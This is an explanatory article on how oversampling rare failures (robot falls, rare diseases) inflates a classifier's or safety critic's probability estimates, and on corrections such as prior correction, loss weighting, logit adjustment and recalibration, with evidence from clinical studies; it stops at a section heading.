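# Inflated failure probabilities from oversampled training data, and how to correct them

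## Why agents are trained on too many failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Engineers use it to train walking robots and driving software, and they often add a model that estimates the chance of a serious failure, such as a fall or a crash. Because these failures are rare, the model's training data usually contain a much higher proportion of them than occurs in practice. This helps the model recognise failures but makes its probability estimates too high. For a robot that falls once in a thousand runs, the model can estimate the chance of a fall as one in two. The size of this error, and whether it can be corrected, depend on how the extra failures entered the data and how the model learns from them.

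### A robot that rarely falls

Suppose a legged robot walks across a hall, and each crossing is an *episode* of 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 steps a second). At every step, a rule called the robot's *policy* determines its *action* (a set of motor commands) from its *state* (its joint angles, speed and tilt). The *true failure rate*, or base rate, is how often failure occurs when the current policy runs in the real environment. If the robot falls in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, this rate is 0.1%. A better policy would have a lower rate on the same floor.

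A *value function* gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. Most systems discount later rewards by a factor just below 1 per step. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when it falls and 0 at every other step, with no discount. A fall ends the episode, so the total reward is either 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of falling. The failure probability is therefore a value function. Researchers call a learned function of this kind a *safety critic*. The one in *Recovery RL* (2020), a method that hands control to a backup policy when risk is high, estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint, for instance by hitting a wall.

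A *transition* records the state, action, reward and next state of a single step. Agents store transitions in a *replay buffer* of limited size, where new entries replace the oldest, and train on random batches from it. In deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, the buffer often holds tens or hundreds of millions of transitions, according to *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022).

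The agent does not wait for the end of an episode to learn from a transition. It builds a *bootstrapped target* out of the reward it has just received and its own current estimate for the next state. Say the robot stumbles from a state with an estimated fall probability of 0.01 into one with an estimate of 0.04, and has not fallen yet. The target is 0 + 0.04. The gap of 0.03 between target and old estimate is the *TD error* (TD stands for temporal difference), and training moves the old estimate part of the way across it. In symbols, the update is

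V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the estimate for the current state, s′ the next state, R the reward, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. News of a fall travels backwards this way. The last state before the fall learns from the fall itself, and the state before that learns from its neighbour's new estimate. If no fall ever turns up in a batch, there is no news to pass back.

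### What plain sampling misses

Suppose a knee motor failure makes a robot fall in 1 episode out of 10,000, and an engineer records 1,000 episodes. The chance that none of them contains a knee failure is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.90. About nine in ten such logs will therefore contain no knee failures, and a learner that relies on the log will estimate their probability as zero. The other logs contain at least one knee failure in 1,000 episodes, so their estimates are at least ten times too high. It takes about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one knee failure, and about a million to estimate the rate to within about 10%. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that, in testing autonomous systems generally, plain Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the policy many times and counting failures, is inefficient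 when failures are extremely improbable.

A replay buffer makes failures even rarer. A buffer of a million transitions, the size *Recovery RL* uses in most of its experiments, holds 2,000 of the robot's episodes and so about two falls of any kind. With batches of 256 transitions, roughly one batch in 2,000 includes the moment of a fall. The two falls also don't stay in the buffer. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes robot buffers full of near-identical routine, in which the unusual contacts and failed grasps are "sampled with vanishing frequency and eventually overwritten". Uniform sampling, which gives every stored transition the same chance of being drawn, is still the default.

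An agent that forgets its failures can repeat them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, ran a standard deep agent on toy problems and found that it kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it was learning. Large penalties did not prevent this, because once the catastrophes had dropped out of the buffer, nothing in the training data discouraged a return. They give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember that it shouldn't.

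Better policies make the shortage worse because they produce fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) quantify the effect on training in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Each training step estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network, from a batch of data. If the critical event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the variance of that estimate is at least 1,000 times what it would be if only the critical samples counted. Their proof assumes that routine data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the size of a sample's gradient is independent of whether the sample is critical. Neither assumption holds exactly, but it is hard to doubt that rarity increases the variance.

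Neglecting a risk also distorts the agent's behavior. *FIRE* (2022) is about where to keep backup copies of services in a network of small servers. Backups take up storage all the time, but servers rarely fail, so an algorithm trained on failures at their natural rate may learn not to keep backups.

### How the extra failures get in

The usual remedy is *oversampling*, which means showing the learner failures more often than they naturally occur. Some teams do it while collecting the data. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a fall predictor for a humanoid robot on 81,920 simulated walks, using shoves, slippery footing, obstacles and control delays of up to 200 milliseconds to make the robot fall. It combined these causes about as often as they coincide on real hardware, but the robot fell in every walk. *Recovery RL* collected data for its safety critic by steering the agent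 at the nearest obstacle. On a physical surgical robot, 649 of 6,000 transitions (11%) contained a violation, and in a simulated maze 1,163 of 10,000 (12%) did.

Other methods collect data as usual but change what they replay. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains simulated opponents to make a driving program fail. The program seldom fails, so the method keeps successes and failures in separate buffers and draws a set share of each batch from each. Lipton and colleagues do the same for their fear model, a network that predicts the probability of catastrophe within a few steps, and fill half of each batch with states that led to one. Other methods need no failure labels. Prioritized replay, for instance, favours transitions with a large TD error.

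Rebalancing methods can handle only a limited amount of imbalance. According to Liu and Feng, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one in safety-critical perception for driving, but the methods they survey usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

### What the extra failures teach

If 100 of the robot's 100,000 episodes end in a fall, the data can be balanced by keeping all 100 falls and picking 100 of the other 99,900 episodes at random. A classifier trained on these 200 episodes without any information about them, such as tilt or joint angles, can do no better than output the share of falls in its training data. That share is 50%, but the fall rate in the hall is 0.1%.

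A handful of terms describe what happened, and everything later rests on them.

The *odds* of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1.

The *sampling ratio*, r, is how many times more likely a given failure example is to be drawn for the training set than a given non-failure example. The balanced set included every fall, and each other episode with probability 1 in 999, so r = 999. Dividing the classifier's odds of 1 to 1 by 999 gives the true odds, 1 to 999.

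A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns a fall probability of 2% to each of 5,000 states, the robot will fall after about 100 of them. The classifier trained on the balanced set is badly miscalibrated.

An *importance weight* is the natural probability of an example divided by the probability with which it was sampled, and it scales how much the example counts in learning. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, use such weights for accidents that happen regardless of what the agent does, like a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Their simulator allows the accident rate to be changed, and their algorithm starts with it at 50%. If the true rate is 0.1%, an accident then gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and an uneventful step gets 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. With these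 weights, the falls among the 200 balanced episodes count for 0.2 out of a total of 200, which matches the true rate of 0.1%.

Oversampling failures can help a model learn what failure looks like, but it also teaches the model to overestimate how often failures happen. Writers on the subject often confuse these two effects.

There is good evidence that oversampling can help. Saxena and Scheinker trained a simulated three-joint arm to push an object around an obstacle, replaying unusual stretches of behaviour more often than routine ones. Success on the rare version of the task rose from 0.49 to 0.69, close to the 0.74 of a variant that had the rare cases labelled for it. Adding full importance weights made training match uniform sampling and removed the gain, so they left the weights out. That is sensible for an arm that has to complete a task, because its success rate does not depend on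 whether any probability inside the system is right. *Recovery RL* also supports oversampling. Its performance fell sharply without pretraining on violations, but on one task 1,000 pretraining transitions did nearly as well as 20,000. The full set held 363 violations, so about 18 were enough if the smaller set had the same proportion.

Useful training examples also don't have to be failures. *Self-driving cars* (2026), a University of Michigan Engineering news release, describes work led by Henry Liu in which training on both crashes and near misses worked better than training heavily on crashes. Near misses were about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing, and they show a vehicle avoiding a crash. The release credits the approach with a 90% improvement in safety performance at a test track, but it doesn't give the crash rates needed to judge that figure.

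Oversampling distorts an outcome's apparent probability only when the same action in the same state can have different results. If the result were always the same, extra copies would change nothing and no correction would be necessary. Kompella and colleagues, who replay the steps leading up to chosen events more often than other steps, give the example of an action that leads with equal probability to either of two final states, only one of which counts as an event. Their extra batches come from runs that reached the event, so that outcome looks more likely than one half. Training a walking robot requires a correction because the same stumble sometimes ends in a fall and sometimes in a recovery, and the sensors never capture everything that determines which.

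*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) shows how easily the two effects are confused. Its safety critic monitors a simulated four-legged robot and corrects the policy's actions when a fall looks likely. Only 20% of each training batch comes from a buffer of safe samples, and the rest comes from an unsafe buffer. If unsafe states naturally made up 0.1% of those the robot encounters, the sampling ratio would be about 4,000. The loss function offsets a small part of this by reducing an unsafe sample's weight by 5% for each step that separates it from the failure. Ju and colleagues nevertheless read the critic's output as the probability of staying safe over the next stretch of steps, and they write that continued replay of unsafe samples helps "maintain calibration". Replay instead helps the critic keep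 its ability to recognize falls, which it does well. On flat ground it gave warning about 30 steps before a failure, against 12 for a predictor built on the *SafeFall* recipe. They also measured its accuracy, missed failures and false alarms, but none of these measures compares the predicted probabilities with how often the robot actually fell.

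## How oversampling inflates a classifier's failure probability, and the exact correction

Balancing the data raised the fall probability estimated by a classifier with no sensor information from 0.1% to 50%. A useful classifier uses the robot's sensor readings to give different episodes different probabilities. Oversampling inflates these too. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of a fall by the sampling ratio r, whatever the sensors show.

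### Why every input gets the same factor

Let x be what the classifier sees, for instance the robot's tilt, speed and joint angles during the first second of a crossing. Let p be the true probability that a crossing with this start ends in a fall. An engineer builds the training set by including each fall with probability a and each uneventful crossing with probability b. Of all the crossings with input x, a fraction p end in a fall and enter the training set with probability a. The remaining 1 − p enter with probability b. Falls therefore make up this share of the training examples with input x:

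q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

A classifier that fits its training data well outputs q. Uneventful crossings make up the rest, b(1 − p) over the same denominator, so dividing one share by the other cancels the denominator:

q / (1 − q) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p) = r × p / (1 − p).

The factor a / b is the sampling ratio r, and x does not appear in it. A steady walk and a bad stumble get the same multiplier. On the logit scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

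logit(q) = logit(p) + log r.

Solving for each probability gives the inflation formula and its inverse:

q = rp / (1 + (r − 1)p)  and  p = q / (q + r(1 − q)).

Copying falls instead of discarding uneventful crossings gives the same result, with a as the number of copies. We can compute r without knowing a and b separately, because it is also the odds of failure in the training set divided by the odds in the real environment. For the balanced robot data, r is 999, as before, and log r is about 6.9.

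The table applies the formula to crossings with different true risks.

| True risk | True odds | Odds × 999 | Probability learned from balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10.1 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 111 | 99.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 999 | 99.9% |

Inverting a row means dividing the output's odds by 999 and converting the result back into a probability. An output of 50% is odds of 1, which become 1 to 999, or 0.1%. An output of 91% is odds of 10.1, which become 1 to 99, or 1%. An output of 99.1% is odds of 111, which become 1 to 9, or 10%.

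Oversampling inflates the probability by a factor that shrinks as the true risk rises. The estimate is 500 times too high for a crossing with a true risk of 0.1%, 91 times at 1% and 10 times at 10%. An engineer who notices that the average estimate is 500 times too high and divides every estimate by 500 will turn 91% into 0.18%, when the true risk is 1%.

The formula also compresses high risks, so all true risks between 10% and 50% end up between 99.1% and 99.9%. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) derives the true risk above which balancing pushes nearby risks together instead of spreading them apart, which is about 3% for r = 999. Rounding errors therefore matter most for the riskiest states. For example, outputs of 99.0% and 99.2% look almost identical but correspond to true risks of 9% and 11%.

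### What has to stay the same

The derivation used the same probability, a, for every fall, so the engineer may favour falls over uneventful crossings but not one sort of fall over another. The distribution of x among failures, and separately among non-failures, must be the same in the training set as in the world. Only the proportions of the two groups may differ, which is called prior shift or label shift.

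Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the label shift assumption with a pneumonia detector. A hospital trains it on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and uses it through a winter outbreak. An infected lung looks the same in January as in August, but more patients are infected, so the same shadow on an X-ray now indicates a higher probability of pneumonia. They add that the assumption suits problems in which the outcome causes the observations, as a disease causes symptoms. When a robot falls, the stumble comes first and helps to cause the fall, so there is no reason to expect the assumption to hold if the robot moves to an icier floor. It does hold for oversampling, because the engineer creates the shift by drawing at random within each outcome, which doesn't change what failures look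 like.

The assumption is easy to break by accident. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the example of a researcher who compares every liver cancer patient in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients have the disease, but they have also sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests, so a model trained on the two groups will partly learn to recognise people who go to hospitals. The same thing happens in robotics if the falls come from a test rig with a slippery mat and the uneventful crossings come from the hall, and no value of r will correct for it.

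This correction is needed when examples were selected by their outcome, but not when they were selected only by their circumstances. *Recovery RL* steered its agent toward the nearest obstacle, which put it in dangerous states more often than usual. But the same action from the same state next to a wall still leads to a collision as often as before. The training data therefore contain too many dangerous states, but the risk of each state is right, and dividing its odds by r would make the estimate too low.

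The sampling ratio can differ from input to input, provided that the engineer knows it. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) derives a version of logistic regression in which every input has its own ratio. For example, an engineer could keep one in ten uneventful crossings on wet floors and one in a thousand on dry ones, then correct each estimate by the ratio for that floor.

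### Four repairs

The simplest correction is to train the classifier on the oversampled data as usual, then divide its predicted odds of failure by r, the factor by which oversampling multiplied the ratio of failures to non-failures. In logistic regression, where the logit is an intercept plus a weighted sum of the inputs, this means subtracting log r from the intercept. King and Zeng call this prior correction. If the model has the right form, the other coefficients need no change, since oversampling shifts every logit by the same amount.

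Prior correction requires the true failure rate, or r itself, and a classifier whose outputs match the frequencies in its own training data. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this second requirement the calibration assumption, and notes that the outputs of a classifier that meets it can be adjusted to any new class frequencies by the same arithmetic. If the classifier is miscalibrated, the correction doesn't remove the error. Suppose a neural network is overconfident and its logits are twice as large as they should be. For a crossing with a true risk of 1%, the right output on balanced data is 91%, but the network gives 99%. Dividing the odds by 999 then yields a risk of about 9%. A crossing with a true risk of 0.01% comes out at 0.001%. The average risk may still look reasonable, even though the first estimate is about nine times too high and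 the second is ten times too low.

Overconfidence of this kind is common. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, attribute it to overfitting and recommend calibrating a network before adjusting its predictions for different class frequencies. The usual calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. They cite work in which temperature scaling was a poor preparation for prior correction and a version with an extra constant for each class did better. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found the prior-correction formula unsuitable for random forests trained on undersampled data.

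**Weighting the loss.** The correction can also go into training. Each example's loss gets its importance weight, which for the balanced robot data is 0.002 for a fall and 1.998 for an uneventful crossing. At an input x, where a share q of the training examples are falls, the average loss for an output f is

−[0.002 q log f + 1.998 (1 − q) log(1 − f)].

The f that minimizes the weighted loss satisfies f / (1 − f) = (0.002 / 1.998) × q / (1 − q). The ratio of the two weights is 1/999, so the output has the true odds and needs no further correction. Weighting requires knowing the true rate before training. If the rate turns out to be wrong, the engineer can retrain or divide the output odds by the remaining error factor.

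King and Zeng compare weighting with prior correction. Weighting uses the data slightly less efficiently, and the usual formula for its standard errors is badly wrong, but it does better when the sample is large and the model has the wrong shape. Suppose the risk of a fall is flat up to a tilt of 8 degrees and then climbs steeply, and the model allows only one slope for all tilts. Weighted training fits the slope to the tilts the robot normally has. Unweighted training on balanced data fits it to a mixture in which half the crossings end in a fall, and prior correction then shifts the intercept without changing that slope. King and Zeng give fixes for the standard errors and for a small-sample bias, and with these they prefer weighting in most cases where the true rate is known.

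The case for the correction is weaker with large neural networks. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that class weights have little effect if the network can separate the classes perfectly. A network that has memorized which of its 200 crossings ended in a fall has a loss of almost zero whatever the weights are. Its outputs are close to 0 or 1, so they carry no information about rates.

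Logit adjustment instead applies the shift during training. The network produces a logit z for each crossing, and the loss is computed on z + log r. On the balanced data, this sum has to match the inflated logit. For a crossing with a true risk of 1%, the inflated logit is 2.3 and log r is 6.9, so the network learns z = 2.3 − 6.9 = −4.6, which is the logit of 1%. In use, the engineer leaves out log r and reads the true risk directly from z. With more than two outcomes, the loss adds to each outcome's logit the log of its training share minus the log of its natural share.

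Menon and colleagues use the same arithmetic in the other direction. Their training images include some classes a hundred times rarer than others, and they want a classifier that gives every class equal consideration. They add each class's log frequency to its logit during training, which makes the network learn logits suited to balanced classes. Like prior correction, logit adjustment needs r. Unlike weighting, it lets the network learn from the extra failures at full weight.

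**Recalibrating on natural data.** For the last repair, the engineer sets aside crossings in which falls occur at their natural rate, runs the trained classifier on them, and fits a curve that maps its scores to the observed outcomes. This method does not use r.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the classifier's score as its only input. If the score is the logit, the fitted curve is logit(p) = A × score + B. For a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on balanced data, the best fit is A = 1 and B = −6.9, which is the same as prior correction. If the network's logits are twice as large as they should be, the best fit has A = 0.5, which also corrects the overconfidence. The score must be a logit, but some implementations use the probability q instead, which forces the corrected logit to be a straight line in q. A straight line can't fit the values in the table, where the true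 logit rises by 2.3 as q goes from 50% to 91% and by another 2.4 as q goes from 91% to 99.1%.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, and it assumes nothing else about the shape. This flexibility means it needs more data, and Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that it tends to overfit small datasets. A held-out set of 10,000 crossings contains only about ten falls, too few to fit the steps reliably. Isotonic regression also assigns a risk of exactly zero to every crossing that scores below the lowest-scoring fall, and a safety system should not use that zero. With only ten falls, even the overall level of risk is uncertain by about a third. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, but it has to estimate them from the same few falls.

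The four repairs agree only under fairly strict conditions. The sampling must have depended only on outcomes, r must be correct, the data must be plentiful and the model must be able to represent the true risk. Prior correction and logit adjustment are closest to each other. Menon and colleagues show that training with the adjusted loss is the same as training an ordinary classifier and adjusting it afterwards, so the two give identical answers in logistic regression if the intercept is not penalized. In a neural network, the constant changes the path of training, and the two can settle on different solutions. Weighting gives different answers from both when the model cannot represent the true risk. Recalibration can repair errors that the other three leave in place, but it needs naturally distributed failures. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) similarly notes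 that the formula is exact for a perfect classifier but does not account for a real one's errors.

The first three all rely on the true failure rate, which an engineer may not know, and estimating it is a separate problem.

### From case-control studies to machine learning

The correction is much older than deep learning. Epidemiologists studying a rare disease might have to follow 100,000 people to find 100 patients, so they instead recruit people who already have the disease and a similar number who don't. This design is called a case-control study, and the balanced robot data are an example. Epidemiologists usually credit the intercept correction to Prentice and Pyke in 1979, according to King and Zeng. Econometricians, who met the same problem in surveys that sampled people by the choices they had made, credit Manski and Lerman in 1977, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.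 Manski and Lerman also introduced the weighted version.

King and Zeng brought the method to the study of war. Their dataset had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of these pairs were at war. Researchers had been measuring a few crude variables for every pair, even though most of the paired countries had nothing to do with each other. King and Zeng proposed keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which would save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data and leave money for better variables. With equal numbers of each, r would be about 291, and the intercept would have to be lowered by 5.7. They advise against collecting more than roughly two to five peaceful cases for each war, because each additional case adds less than the one before.

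They also found that ordinary logistic regression on limited natural data underestimates the probability of rare events, because a handful of events covers too little of the range of conditions in which such events occur. For a simple model with one input, they approximate the error in the intercept as (m − 0.5) / (nm(1 − m)), where n is the number of examples and m is the share of events. With 10,000 crossings and 10 falls, this is about −0.05, so the odds come out 5% too low. With balanced data, m is 0.5 and the error is zero. This is an argument for balancing, but balancing also inflates the odds by a factor of 999, which is a much larger error than the one it removes.

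Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gave machine learning a general theorem for converting a probability that is correct under one base rate into the correct probability under another. The proof involves only one unknown for each example, the ratio of how likely its features are among failures to how likely they are among non-failures. This likelihood ratio does not change with the base rate, so it cancels. Elkan stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities, regardless of how a program estimates them, and that it lets a classifier be used on a population different from the one it was trained on. The paper is mainly about using rebalancing to make decisions reflect unequal costs of errors.

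*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the correction for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by its natural share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to sum to one. If a classifier trained on the balanced robot data gives a fall a probability of 91%, the products are 0.91 × 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.00182 for the fall and 0.09 × 0.999 / 0.5 = 0.17982 for the uneventful crossing. Rescaling them gives the fall a probability of about 1%. This form is convenient when a robot can slip, trip or lose a motor and each kind of failure has its own sampling ratio. Most of the paper describes a method for estimating the natural shares when they are unknown.

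Dal Pozzolo and colleagues wrote it for undersampling. If β is the fraction of non-failures that stay in the training set, then

p = βq / (βq − q + 1).

Here β is 1/r. With β = 1/999 and q = 0.91, the formula again gives 1%. Later papers on calibration call this version "analytical calibration", but it is the epidemiologists' intercept shift in another notation.

### Why ranking scores cannot show the problem

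Papers on rare events often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the failures a classifier catches against its false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The inflation formula preserves that order, turning 0.1%, 1% and 10% into 50%, 91% and 99.1%. A classifier that overstates the risk 500-fold therefore has the same AUC as its corrected version. The same is true of the area under the precision-recall curve when both versions are tested on the same data.

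The choice of test data can hide the problem too. If an engineer trains on half of the balanced set and tests on the other half, falls make up half of the test crossings, so a classifier that gives an average risk of 50% will look calibrated. The inflation shows only when the test data has the natural rate of falls and the measure compares probabilities with frequencies, as the Brier score does (the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1).

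Even then, an overall average can mislead because nearly all of the data are uneventful. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes results by Wallace and Dahabreh, who showed that classifiers trained on imbalanced data can have good overall calibration and still underestimate the probability of the rare class. They propose computing the Brier score separately for the examples of each class. No single score is enough. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.1% for every crossing is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

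Resampling can still change the AUC because a real classifier has estimation errors. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analyse this for undersampling. Discarding ordinary cases makes the estimates noisier but also spreads out the low probabilities, and the ranking improves where the spreading outweighs the noise. In their simulation with 5% positive cases, the spreading outweighed the noise at 89% of the test points when they balanced the classes completely. At those points, the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75.

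Their analysis depends heavily on treating the noise as an error added to the probability. If the noise is in the logit, as it more nearly is in logistic regression and neural networks, balancing adds a constant to every logit without spreading the logits out, and the remaining effect is the loss of data. Elkan is also sceptical, arguing that changing the balance has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. Either way, a higher AUC after resampling is evidence about the ranking and doesn't show whether a stated risk of 50% is accurate.

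### Synthetic failures break the formula

When real failures are scarce, many engineers manufacture more. The best-known method is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which dates from 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it. SMOTE picks a real failure, picks one of its five nearest neighbours among the other failures, and places a new example at a random point on the straight line between them:

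x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

Copying real falls leaves their distribution unchanged on average, but interpolating between them changes it. Suppose the engineer has eight recorded falls, four with the robot leaning back about 12 degrees and four with it leaning forward by the same amount. Each fall has only three neighbours of its own type, so two of its five nearest neighbours are of the opposite type. About two fifths of the synthetic falls will therefore lie between leaning back and leaning forward, and some will show a robot standing upright, even though upright robots hardly ever fall.

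Let f(x) be how common the input x is among real failures, and g(x) how common it is among the failures in the training set, real and synthetic together. Repeating the derivation gives

training odds = r × [g(x) / f(x)] × true odds.

Copying makes g equal to f, so the bracket drops out. After SMOTE the bracket remains, and its value depends on x. Dividing by r still leaves the estimated risk far too high for an upright robot, because f is almost zero there and g is not. At a lean of 20 degrees the corrected risk is too low, because interpolation never reaches beyond the most extreme recorded falls, which makes g smaller than f.

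Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on models trained with SMOTE and found that it did not improve their calibration. Liu suggests that a plausible explanation is the change in what failures look like, and leaves the formal analysis to others. The bracket in the equation shows that some distortion is unavoidable whenever g and f differ. Its size depends on the data. Where failures form one dense cluster, neighbours are close together, so the synthetic points land among the real ones and the bracket stays near 1.

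Like prior correction, importance weights and logit adjustment fail because they use one number per outcome. Recalibration does not depend on the formula, and it worked in Liu's tests where the formula had not. However, Platt scaling (with a positive slope) and isotonic regression never reverse the order of two scores. If SMOTE has led the classifier to give an upright robot a higher failure score than one that is leaning dangerously, recalibration cannot rank the leaning robot higher.

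Recalibration also needs held-out data without synthetic failures, which many projects lack. From a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it. The held-out part then contains synthetic failures and has the same artificial balance as the training part, so a recalibration curve fitted to it will leave the probabilities inflated.

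## How well the corrections work on ordinary classifiers

Researchers who design resampling methods rarely check whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies in this field and found none that reported a calibration measure. Most of the evidence comes from medical statistics, because doctors act on predicted risks and many diseases are rare.

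These studies often report the *calibration intercept*, the constant one must add to a model's logits to match the outcomes in a test set. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high. Balancing the training data adds log r to every logit, so the intercept of a balanced model should be about −log r.

### Logistic regression

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested logistic regression on simulated patients in 24 scenarios. The training sets had 2,500 or 5,000 patients and 3 to 24 predictors, and the event occurred in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. They balanced the data by discarding non-events (undersampling), copying events or applying SMOTE. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and tested every model on 100,000 new patients.

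Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, they were −0.7 or lower at an event rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The corresponding values of −log r are −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6. At a 1% event rate, the balanced models overstated the odds about a hundredfold, as the formula implies.

The same thing happened in real data on 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about 20% of which were malignant. Log r was 1.44, the balanced models had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50, and the unbalanced models had intercepts close to zero.

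Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted only the intercept on the original, unbalanced training data. This amounts to prior correction with a constant that is estimated rather than computed. It brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The correction failed in one scenario, where undersampling had left about 25 events and 25 non-events for a model with 24 predictors. With so little data, some combination of predictors often separates the two groups perfectly, and unpenalized logistic regression then has no finite solution.

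Moving the intercept does not change the spread of the predictions. Statisticians measure the spread with the *calibration slope*, the number by which one should multiply the logits to correct it. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent copying, gave slopes below 1, which means the predictions were too extreme. This is probably because 25 events copied until they match 2,475 non-events in number look like far more evidence than they are, so the model fits accidental patterns in them.

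### Other models on clinical data

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar simulation with six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Events occurred in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients. On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than the same algorithm trained on unbalanced data. With 2% events, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.02 without balancing and between 0.15 and 0.19 with it. Predicting a risk of zero for everyone would also have scored 0.02.

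They report that recalibration could not always repair the damage. However, they adjusted only the intercept, so the failures were in models with the wrong slope. Platt scaling, which also fits a slope, might have done better.

Random forests trained on copied events were an exception. They usually stayed calibrated in the simulations, but not in a test on intensive-care patients. Carriero and colleagues do not settle on a reason. One possible explanation is that a deep decision tree keeps splitting the data until each leaf holds a single class. Ten copies of an event in such a leaf give the same output as one copy, so copying raises the predicted risk only close to the recorded events.

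*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested class balancing on real patient data from published clinical prediction tasks. The ten datasets covered 605,842 patients, with event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. The researchers invited the developers of several of the models to retrain them, changing only the class balance. Balancing did not improve discrimination overall. The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling by copying and −0.01 for SMOTE, and undersampling made no significant difference. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

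Their results also allow a direct check of the formula, though they did not do one themselves. The table compares log r, computed from each dataset's event rate, with the size of the calibration intercepts they measured. The sign of every intercept means that the rare outcome's probability was overestimated.

| Task | Model | Event rate | log r | Undersampling | Copying | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
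| Coronary artery disease | Logistic regression | 11.1% | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Death in sepsis | Gradient boosting | 7.4% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Self-reported diabetes | Neural network | 13.9% | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | Gradient boosting | 4.0% | 3.18 | 3.42 | 3.27 | 1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | Gradient boosting | 4.6% | 3.03 | 3.16 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

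Undersampling follows the formula in every row, whatever the model, and copying follows it in four rows out of five. SMOTE follows it for coronary disease and sepsis but falls well short of it in the last two rows. Dividing the odds by r after using SMOTE on the intensive-care data would make most of the risks more than ten times too low.

In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived how probabilities in data balanced by random undersampling or by copying relate to those in the original data. They used this relation to convert a balanced model's predictions back to the original scale. They tested this method, which they call a plug-in estimator, on logistic regression and tree-based models, using two kinds of simulation and data from the International Stroke Trial. The balanced models were very poorly calibrated.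 The converted predictions were generally better calibrated and ranked patients equally well.

### Tree ensembles, small samples and SMOTE

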